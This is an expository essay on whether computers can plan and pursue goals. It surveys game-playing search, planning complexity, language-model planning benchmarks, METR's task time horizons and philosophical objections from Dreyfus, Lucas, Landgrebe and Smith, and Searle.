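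AlphaZero needs the rules of the game for its search. DeepMind's MuZero, which followed in 2019, learns its world model from experience. The model predicts only what the search uses, namely rewards, promising moves and the likely outcome, without reproducing the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also set records on a collection of 57 Atari video games, where nobody had written down the rules in a form a planner could use.

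### Acting well without a search

A trained policy, which maps each situation straight to an action, can play well without any search. DeepMind measured this with AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that played only Go. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the program that beat the European champion in 2015. Search added more than 2,000 points, but the network alone could already compete with professionals.

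In 2024 Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on 10 million chess games in which the chess engine Stockfish had scored the legal moves. Without searching, the network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. Stockfish had done the searching beforehand, and training compressed the results into the network's weights. Similarly, a firm that follows a good manual benefits from its writers' planning, but runs into trouble in cases they didn't foresee.

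A network may also plan internally without a search procedure in its code. In 2025 Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They found internal activity that corresponded to where the network would push each box, and when they altered that activity, the network followed the altered plan. Checking whether programmers gave a system a planning algorithm is therefore not enough to tell whether it plans.

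### Limits that apply to every planner

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any in that class, and hardly any computer scientist expects to find a method that solves all its cases quickly. A planning problem described by n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ states, and its shortest solution may pass through nearly all of them. With 300 facts, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe.

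Planning gets harder when the planner cannot observe everything that matters. A shopkeeper sees sales but not how many people considered coming in, so has to act on probabilities. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that if there is also no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether there is a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. They also showed that no algorithm can approximate the best chance of success in every case.

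These theorems are about finding exact answers for every possible problem, which few people need. In Blocksworld, a standard test in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, finding the shortest plan is hard in general, but finding some plan is easy. The hand can put every block on the table and build the new stacks from there, with at most two moves per block. Similarly, AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, though it doesn't play perfectly.

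Limiting the horizon also helps. Most planners give less weight to the distant future, if only because the business may not exist by then. Suppose each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, and no period can bring in more than $100. Everything after the first hundred periods is then worth less than three cents in total. A planner can ignore those periods with almost no loss, and the remaining problem is decidable.

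People face the same limits, because the theorems apply to anyone who tries to solve these problems by following a procedure. A chief executive doesn't find the optimal strategy for a company. Managers instead look for an option that is good enough and then stop, which Simon coined the word "satisficing" to describe. So the complexity of planning would limit machines more than people only if brains could do something that no algorithm can.

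### What a capable agent must know about the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must have a world model, even if it doesn't search. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that a machine that keeps reacting to its surroundings doesn't need to represent them, because the world is its own best model.

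*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people apply the phrase "world model" to video generators and simulators as well as to models that predict how an environment changes. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which also appear in the Bellman equation.

Their theorem rests on assumptions about the environment, the goals and the agent. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. An example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent need not be perfect.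 For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof infers a probability from the agent's choices. For example, if an advertisement fills a shop 60% of the time, the agent may be offered two goals, each with a different opening move. Both involve running the advertisement 100 times. The first goal is met if the shop fills at most 50 times, and the second if it fills more than 50 times. A competent agent makes the opening move for the second goal, which is much more likely to succeed. If the experimenter keeps raising the threshold, the agent switches to the first goal at around 60, which reveals the probability. For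 an agent with a failure rate of 20%, the formula limits the error to 0.11 at a depth of 51 sub-goals and 0.035 at a depth of 501.

The longer the sequences an agent can handle, the more accurate its knowledge must be, even if it fails fairly often. Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that badly violated their assumption about competence. *General agents contain world models* exempts agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. In the shop example, such an agent would never advertise. Nobody can extract a useful estimate from the choices of an agent like this, even a perfect one.

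The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent consults a model when it acts. It also allows large relative errors for rare events, so an agent could run a business well in ordinary years while knowing very little about how a bank run unfolds. The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, fixed and fully observable, and a real economy is none of these. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

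### Whether language models can plan

For several years the best evidence was that language models couldn't plan. In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models based largely on Blocksworld. The following year they reported that GPT-4, then the strongest model, produced valid plans on its own for only about 12% of problems of several types. It solved about a third of the Blocksworld puzzles, but fewer than 5% when the researchers gave the actions unrelated names, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner. Kambhampati concluded that the models were retrieving something that resembled a plan from their training data.

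Models that reason at length before answering did much better. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. It solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the renamed ones, but only 24% of a harder set that needed plans of 20 to 40 steps.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test than PlanBench, whose Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks. Their puzzles have up to 477 blocks and can take more than a thousand steps. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core. Two of them, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won tracks of the 2023 competition. The researchers also reran the tests with every name replaced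 by a random string.

| System | Problems solved (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

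Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, beat all three planners on the ordinary problems and nearly matched the best of them when the names were random. GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps. A single impossible step makes a whole plan invalid, so a system that only matched familiar phrases would be very unlikely to produce a valid plan that long.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure despite the random names. For instance, it worked out that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its results. With random names, its total fell by seven problems both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

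The language models' performance still varies by domain. In Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration vehicles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 problems and the classical planner LAMA solved 34. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They typically need seconds on one core, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. If a problem is already written in a planner's formal language, a language model is usually the more expensive choice. But few business problems come in that form, and a language model can start from an ordinary description in English.

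### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model produces one token at a time, so a correct written plan doesn't show whether the model looks ahead as it writes. To investigate this, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one couplet, the first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model's second line compared his hunger to that of a starving rabbit.

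Lindsey and colleagues found that the model considered possible rhymes before writing the second line, rather than looking for one when it reached the end. Activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led sensibly to that word, even though it doesn't rhyme with the first line. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

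This evidence is stronger than the correlations Arghal and colleagues found in a grid-walking model, because changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it. But the plan covered only a single line of verse, and the researchers found words chosen in advance in only about half the poems they examined. Still, the experiment shows that training a network to predict the next token can produce one that selects an outcome and then works towards it.

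### How long a task AI systems can finish

Unlike most work, planning puzzles have exact rules. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tests AI systems on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

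To measure it, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no usable times for 29% of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's value instead. METR then runs the model as an agent, with tools, usually six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results:

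log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The constant α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when log₂ t = α/β. If α is 4.9 and β is 0.7, the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The 80% horizon is about 32 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate required.

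The table combines estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) with the figure that Cotra gave for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
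| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. On the revised set of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

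The speed of this growth is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. These errors never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend but find that equal proportional increases in horizon don't represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

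By mid-2026 the test could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR has warned since May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test set included only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than another recent Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose answers a program can check.

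A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily replace somebody for a day and a half, because METR compares models with a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and uses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running a set of tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that, at 80% reliability, the horizons they imply are 33 times as long as the horizon for research work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. His benchmark figures are partly extrapolated from a different index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a large gap between tidy tasks and real work is consistent with METR's own findings.

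For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, or to much of what a chief executive does, because the results may take months to arrive and even then be hard to score.

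Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that very long tasks are a separate obstacle. One person has to fix a bug from start to finish, because each step depends on what the last one revealed, but a month of software work divides fairly well into pieces, and projects that take years almost always do. If agents could reliably finish 80-hour pieces, some could divide up the work and keep records while others carried it out, and the team could keep making progress on a project of any size. That would be means-ends analysis on the scale of an organisation, with sub-goals going to different workers. Cotra thinks it probably won't work completely, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that no task list captures. She suggests that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

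## The argument that planning is computable, and the objections to it

Whether today's agents can run a six-month project is an engineering question. The possibility claim concerns what any computer could ever do, and the usual argument for it starts from people, who plan with a physical organ:

1. Planning and optimisation are processes that turn information into choices.
2. People carry out these processes with a physical brain.
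3. Whatever a physical system does in this way, a computer can do closely enough.
4. Pursuing a goal is such a process joined to action.
5. So a computer can pursue goals.

Alan Turing, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and David Chalmers each supplied parts of this argument, though none of them put it in quite this form.

The first premise matters because planning produces information, so a good enough simulation of planning yields a real plan. A program that simulates a dispatcher ordering a van's deliveries has actually worked out the order, whereas a program that simulates a storm produces no rain. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) describes all problem solving in these terms. Stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. The dispatcher's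 test might be that every parcel arrives before noon.

The fourth premise adds only a link to the world. In a language-model agent, the harness provides that link by carrying out the model's requests. Most of the difficulty is in the third premise.

### From clerks to brains

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and many thousands of them worked for businesses, governments and research establishments. Turing's 1936 paper analysed what such people can do by rote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains. In this analysis, a clerk writes symbols from a limited stock on squared paper, can take in only so many squares at once, and is in one of a limited number of states of mind. The symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind determine the next step.

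A finite table can therefore describe everything the clerk does. If the clerk has ten states of mind and looks at one of twelve symbols at a time, the table has 120 rows. Each row gives the symbol to write, the square to look at next and the state to enter. A machine can follow the table as well as a person can. Turing also described a universal machine, which takes the table of any other machine as part of its input and does what that machine would do. A modern computer is essentially a universal machine with limited memory.

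Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at what is now called the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result in finitely many steps, requires nothing beyond pencil and paper, and calls for no insight or ingenuity. Long division is an effective method, but it isn't obvious that there is one for deciding how to win back a customer.

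The thesis therefore can't establish the third premise, although people often cite it as if it did. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that the thesis does nothing to support the view that inner computations explain the mind. Pigliucci (2013) quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland's similar warning that the thesis does not entail that a Turing machine can simulate the brain.

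Physics gives the premise better support. In his emulation argument, set out in *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts behave and interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it, he argues, by simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. If they do, he concludes, there will be human-level AI. He thinks emulation will be possible because a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and so can simulate anything made of them. This empirical claim could turn out to be false, but nobody has found a process in the brain that contradicts it.

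"Closely enough" needs care, because nerve signals vary continuously and a digital computer moves in discrete steps. Turing (1950) answered this worry with the example of a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities. Asked for the value of π, it might give a slightly different answer each time. A digital computer can't predict which answer will come, but it can choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would then struggle to tell the two machines apart. Noise makes the task easier. Suppose random disturbances shift a nerve signal by about 1% of its range. A computer that rounds the signal to one of 1,024 levels makes an error of at most 0.05%, small compared with the noise the brain already copes with.

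Chalmers also argues that engineers should be able to produce something comparable to human intelligence without copying a brain, because evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight and engineers have foresight. One could reply that evolution was extraordinarily lucky or needed a history too long to repeat, but that would make human-level AI hard to find but not impossible.

Newell and Simon took a more experimental approach. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that stores patterns standing for things and has processes that create, copy and change those patterns. They hypothesised that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By this they meant behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its environment as broadly as human behaviour does, so their hypothesis comes close to the possibility claim. They said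 that the hypothesis could be false and could be settled only by evidence about the natural world.

The argument that computers can plan requires only that physical symbol systems be sufficient for intelligence, not that they be necessary. Neural networks cast doubt on necessity, since a single weight doesn't usually represent anything. The hypothesis that they are both survives if any string of zeros and ones counts as symbols, but then it means little more than that intelligence can run on a digital machine. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* quotes David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau as saying that, on this reading, only "a dualist or some other sort of mystic" would deny sufficiency.

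### Programs that already plan

A shorter argument relies on existing programs rather than on claims about brains or physics. If planning means comparing courses of action by their consequences before acting, then computers can plan, because AlphaZero and classical planners already do this.

The argument from AlphaZero is simple, but its conclusion is narrow. It proves that a computer can plan at chess, and a critic can accept that while denying that a computer could ever plan a product launch. The argument from the brain covers everything people can plan, but it relies on a premise about physics that critics can dispute.

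Language models have narrowed the gap between the two arguments, because they start from a problem in ordinary English and some complete software tasks that take people many hours. Each improvement lets the shorter argument establish more. A critic who says that no computer will ever perform some kind of planning has to explain where the improvement must stop, and why.

### What a buyer would notice

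Critics of the argument raise two different objections. Some argue that people can do something no computer will ever do. If so, a firm that replaces a manager with a machine will sooner or later get worse decisions. Others argue that a computer might do everything a manager does and still not really want, understand or intend anything. The firm would get the same decisions from the machine even if this second objection were right.

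A firm pays for orders placed, prices set and customers kept. Suppose two systems run identical warehouses and make the same choices in every circumstance, but only one has real goals. The firm could not tell them apart by any test, so it would have no reason to pay more for one than the other. Chalmers reasons similarly, measuring intelligence purely by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He says that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent.

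However, some customers pay for an inner state, such as the sincere concern of a friend or a priest, and may value an exact imitation less. A system without real goals might also be unreliable in situations that nobody has tested. But then it would behave differently from a system with real goals, and the critic would be making a claim about performance, which we can check against evidence.

The objections correspond fairly closely to the premises. If sound, the objections to the first three would show that there is something machines can't do, while the objections to the fourth would have no bearing on how well machines perform.

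### Judging what is relevant

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the first premise in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and for decades afterwards. He argued that before planning can turn information into choices, somebody has to decide which information matters. A shopkeeper whose sales fall might think about the weather, the roadworks outside or a rival's new sign, and will ignore millions of other facts, such as the number of bricks in the wall, though the wall may matter next month if a crack appears. A programmer could write rules for picking out the relevant facts, but which rule applies depends on the situation, and recognising the situation also requires picking out the relevant facts, so adding more rules repeats the problem. Dreyfus concluded that people rely on skills and bodily familiarity with the world, and that these don't consist of following rules.

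Turing had already considered a version of this argument, using traffic lights. A driver may have a rule to stop at red and another to go at green, but these rules don't cover a fault that makes both lights appear together. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality. But he pointed out that the driver could still be a mechanism governed by laws of behaviour, in the way that laws of nature govern the driver's body.

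The regress defeats a program that consults written rules of relevance, but a neural network doesn't consult any, because it has learned from examples which features of its input to respond to. Dreyfus's argument was mainly about machines that follow rules for handling symbols, and as Chalmers notes, he allowed that the brain might be another sort of mechanical system, such as a network. He later doubted that networks would generalise as people do unless they had humanlike bodies and needs.

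Existing systems are counterexamples to the claim that a machine can't pick out what matters in an ordinary situation. A language model that reads a customer's rambling complaint usually finds the part that calls for a refund, though it has no body and nobody has given it a rule for doing so. The remaining objection is a matter of degree. Agents still do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and they sometimes pursue an irrelevant detail, as when a model in a grid picked up a key that opened nothing. A buyer should take such failures seriously, but they have been getting less frequent, which wouldn't happen if machines were incapable of picking out what matters.

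Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, revive the objection in a more radical form, which they intend to cover neural networks too. Living things, they argue, inhabit a "large world" in which hardly any problem comes well defined. An algorithm inhabits a "small world", whose possible contents somebody has fixed in advance. Turning a large-world problem into a small-world one is what they call relevance realization, and they give several reasons why no algorithm can fully do it:

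- Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, so they don't form a set that a program could search.
- Relevant features have no property in common across situations, so there is no general definition for a program to apply.
- If finding the right frame for a problem is itself an optimisation, it needs a frame of its own, and so on without end.

These are good reasons to doubt that anybody could write a complete formal theory of relevance. It is less clear whether they also limit what a machine can do. People have no such theory either, but they notice what matters often enough to get by, and a machine would only have to do the same.

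A fixed format also restricts a system less than the phrase "small world" suggests. A language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a person can use them to describe the crack in the wall or a kind of business that didn't exist last year. Similarly, the eye has a fixed set of light receptors, but people can still see things they have never seen before.

Jaeger and colleagues concede that their view requires no new forces or laws of physics, and that algorithms can "mimic" or "emulate" relevance realization, though never capture it entirely. The argument about planning depends on how good that mimicry can get. If the known laws determine how an organism behaves, apart from chance, a sufficiently detailed simulation would behave in the same sort of way, including in situations its programmers never listed. Otherwise, something else must help determine the organism's behaviour,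 which would be a discovery in physics.

Engineers have meanwhile begun to use the theory as a source of designs. John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors, published an account of relevance realization with others in 2012. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates that account into computational principles for organising very large bodies of text. Its two main lessons are that relevance depends on the task and emerges through continued interaction with the environment. A language-model agent already interacts this way to some extent, since what it finds with one tool call influences what it looks for with the next. All of this is consistent with the claim that a machine only mimics relevance realization, but it makes the mimicry more useful to buyers.

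### Gödel's theorem and the physical brain

Somebody who believes that an immaterial mind steers the body will reject the second premise. Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important form of resistance that remains. He has some sympathy with the idea that consciousness isn't physical, but sees little evidence that anything non-physical influences behaviour in a way that nobody could emulate. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose sought such evidence in mathematics. Their argument, which Lucas published in 1961, uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier:

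1. Suppose that a machine captures all of a person's mathematical reasoning. Its possible proofs then form a formal system, F, which is a set of axioms and exact rules.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G, which is true exactly when F cannot prove G.
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove G. So G is true.
4. The person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, which F cannot prove.
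5. So the machine doesn't capture all of the person's reasoning after all. The same goes for any other machine.

The weak point is the fourth step. The reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can normally prove that conditional itself. To conclude that G is true, the person would have to know that F is consistent. Nobody has any way of knowing that about a system describing everything a human mathematician could ever come to believe. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building a system that seemed obviously sound to him, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

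Turing gave a similar reply eleven years before Lucas published. He imagined describing one machine to another and asking whether the described machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. For some descriptions, the machine being asked must answer wrongly or never answer. Turing wrote that people may feel superior when this happens, but that they often give wrong answers themselves, and that outwitting one machine doesn't mean outwitting all machines at once.

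Penrose also proposed that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial devices that use the same processes. His reply defends the possibility of artificial intelligence, but not the claim that an ordinary computer is enough, so the third premise still depends on the fourth step being flawed. Penrose's proposal also requires physics that nobody has confirmed.

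No amount of success by computers would refute Lucas directly, because every new machine that proves theorems has a sentence it can't prove. But his argument doesn't imply any failure that a firm would notice. A manager never has to certify the consistency of a formal system that describes the manager's own mind. Even if Lucas were right about mathematicians, his argument would give no reason to think that a computer must be bad at pricing, hiring or negotiation.

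### Systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), reject the third premise on different grounds. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and they argue that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that can run on a computer. Jonathan Simon (2023), reviewing the book, lists the seven features that make a system fully complex in their sense. These include a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, a changing boundary between the system and its surroundings, and chaos, which means that small differences at the start may lead to large ones later. The argument also applies to the environment, since an economy has the same features as a brain.

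Chaos makes prediction hard, but building a system that behaves like a brain doesn't require predicting what any particular brain will do. For example, suppose we start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). If two starting values differ by a millionth, the gap roughly doubles at each step, and after about twenty steps the two sequences are effectively unrelated. Yet almost every starting value gives a sequence that is above 0.75 a third of the time. A computer that rounds its numbers soon departs from the exact sequence, but it can easily produce sequences with the right overall pattern. Similarly, a firm that wants an artificial manager needs decisions about as good as its present manager's, and doesn't need to predict exactly what that manager would have said.

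In a later essay, *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith give the climate, along with the brain, as an example of a system that models can never fully capture. They are surely right about the climate, but climate models are still useful. Simon accepts that approximations get harder to find as systems become more chaotic and changeable. But Landgrebe and Smith must argue that suitable approximations are never available, which he calls "extremely ambitious". William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, concludes that Landgrebe and Smith establish at most a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one.

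Another gap in their argument is its first step, which Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarises as the claim that building general AI requires emulating in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence. AlphaZero beats every human at chess without emulating a chess player's brain, and developers train language models without writing equations to describe the people whose text they use. Evolution also produced human intelligence without a model of the brain.

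As for the economy, human managers can't model it fully either, and they have to act on rough guesses.

Smith made a testable prediction. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), he allowed that machine learning can outperform people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", but denied that it could discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment. Conversation and software engineering are hardly confined settings with complete rules, and language models now do both well enough for people to pay for them. The limit of machine learning therefore isn't where Smith placed it, though this doesn't prove that machines will master every open environment.

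### Learning from human examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept the idea that cognition is computation as a useful tool for their science, but conclude that nobody will build a machine that thinks as people do. They doubt that engineers could find the right program. They imagine an engineer in ideal conditions, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as time allows and use any learning method, and who must produce a program that behaves in a humanlike way noticeably more often than chance would. They offer a proof that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. The proof assumes, as nearly all computer scientists do, that certain well-known hard problems have no fast solution.

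If this were right, the possibility claim would still be true, since the program would exist and a computer could run it. But engineers would have no practical way of finding the program by machine learning.

Michael Guerzhoy replied within months, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He argues that if the proof were sound, it would also prove that no computer can learn to classify pictures like those in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Neural networks have done this successfully since 2012, so either the proof or the conclusion drawn from it must be wrong.

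The proof shows that no single method can learn from all the sources of examples that a fast program could generate, including the most awkward. Guerzhoy objects that human behaviour is only one particular source and has a great deal of structure, which the proof leaves out. A proof about human behaviour would need a precise definition of "humanlike". It would also have to account for the learning system's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. For example, an image network may treat a cat in the left corner much like a cat in the right corner, so it doesn't have to learn the same thing twice.

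By 1950, Turing had written a short program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anybody to learn enough from its replies to predict a new one. Programs like that are easy to run but practically impossible to learn from examples, so no method can learn everything. People can't be entirely like that program, because apprentices learn from masters, and new managers from experienced ones, after seeing fairly few cases.

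Guerzhoy's reply refutes the proof but does not prove the opposite. How much of human planning a machine can learn, and with what resources, is still a question for experiment, and machines have done well in the experiments so far. A firm also does not need a planner that resembles a person. AlphaZero did not have to, and neither does an agent rewarded in training only for results.

### Whether the goals are real

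John Searle objects to the fourth premise while granting that the machine could perform perfectly. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. The man looks up the shapes, copies out others as the book directs, and passes them back. The rules are good enough that his answers can't be told apart from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

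The Chinese room argument applies just as well to goals. Suppose the slips passed to the man contain a company's accounts, and his answers are orders to its suppliers. The company prospers, but the man does not know it exists, and it would be odd to say that he wants it to make a profit.

One popular reply is that the man is only part of the system, as a nerve cell is only part of the brain, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Another reply is to connect the program to cameras and motors, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. This fits Newell and Simon's account of symbols, in which an expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on the object. By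 that standard, the order numbers in a purchasing agent designate real orders. Searle answered that cameras only supply more symbols.

Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years without agreeing. Better AI won't settle it, because Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect, so no test result can count against him. Turing had met the same difficulty in a lecture by the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this view means the only way to know whether anybody thinks is to be that person, and that most people prefer the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

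The philosopher Ned Block imagined an even simpler machine, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up the right one. Most people would agree that such a machine isn't intelligent, however well it talks. But nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that copes with new situations must therefore work out its answers somehow.

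Some critics argue that a program's goals are only those of its users. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If she meant that a machine can't do anything its makers didn't foresee, experience has refuted her. Turing reported that machines often surprised him, because people don't see all the consequences of the instructions they give. He also proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards that make a behaviour more likely and punishments that make it less likely. Reinforcement learning now works in broadly this way.

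If the objection is that the machine's ultimate purpose comes from somebody else, it is often true, but it doesn't weaken the incentive claim. An employee with no personal interest in selling insurance may still sell a lot of it. Dennett added that human purposes also have an outside source, since natural selection shaped people's basic wants in ways that served their genes. And a firm would much prefer an agent whose goals came from the firm to one that came up with its own. Whether training reliably gives an agent the goals its buyer intended is a separate and more worrying question.

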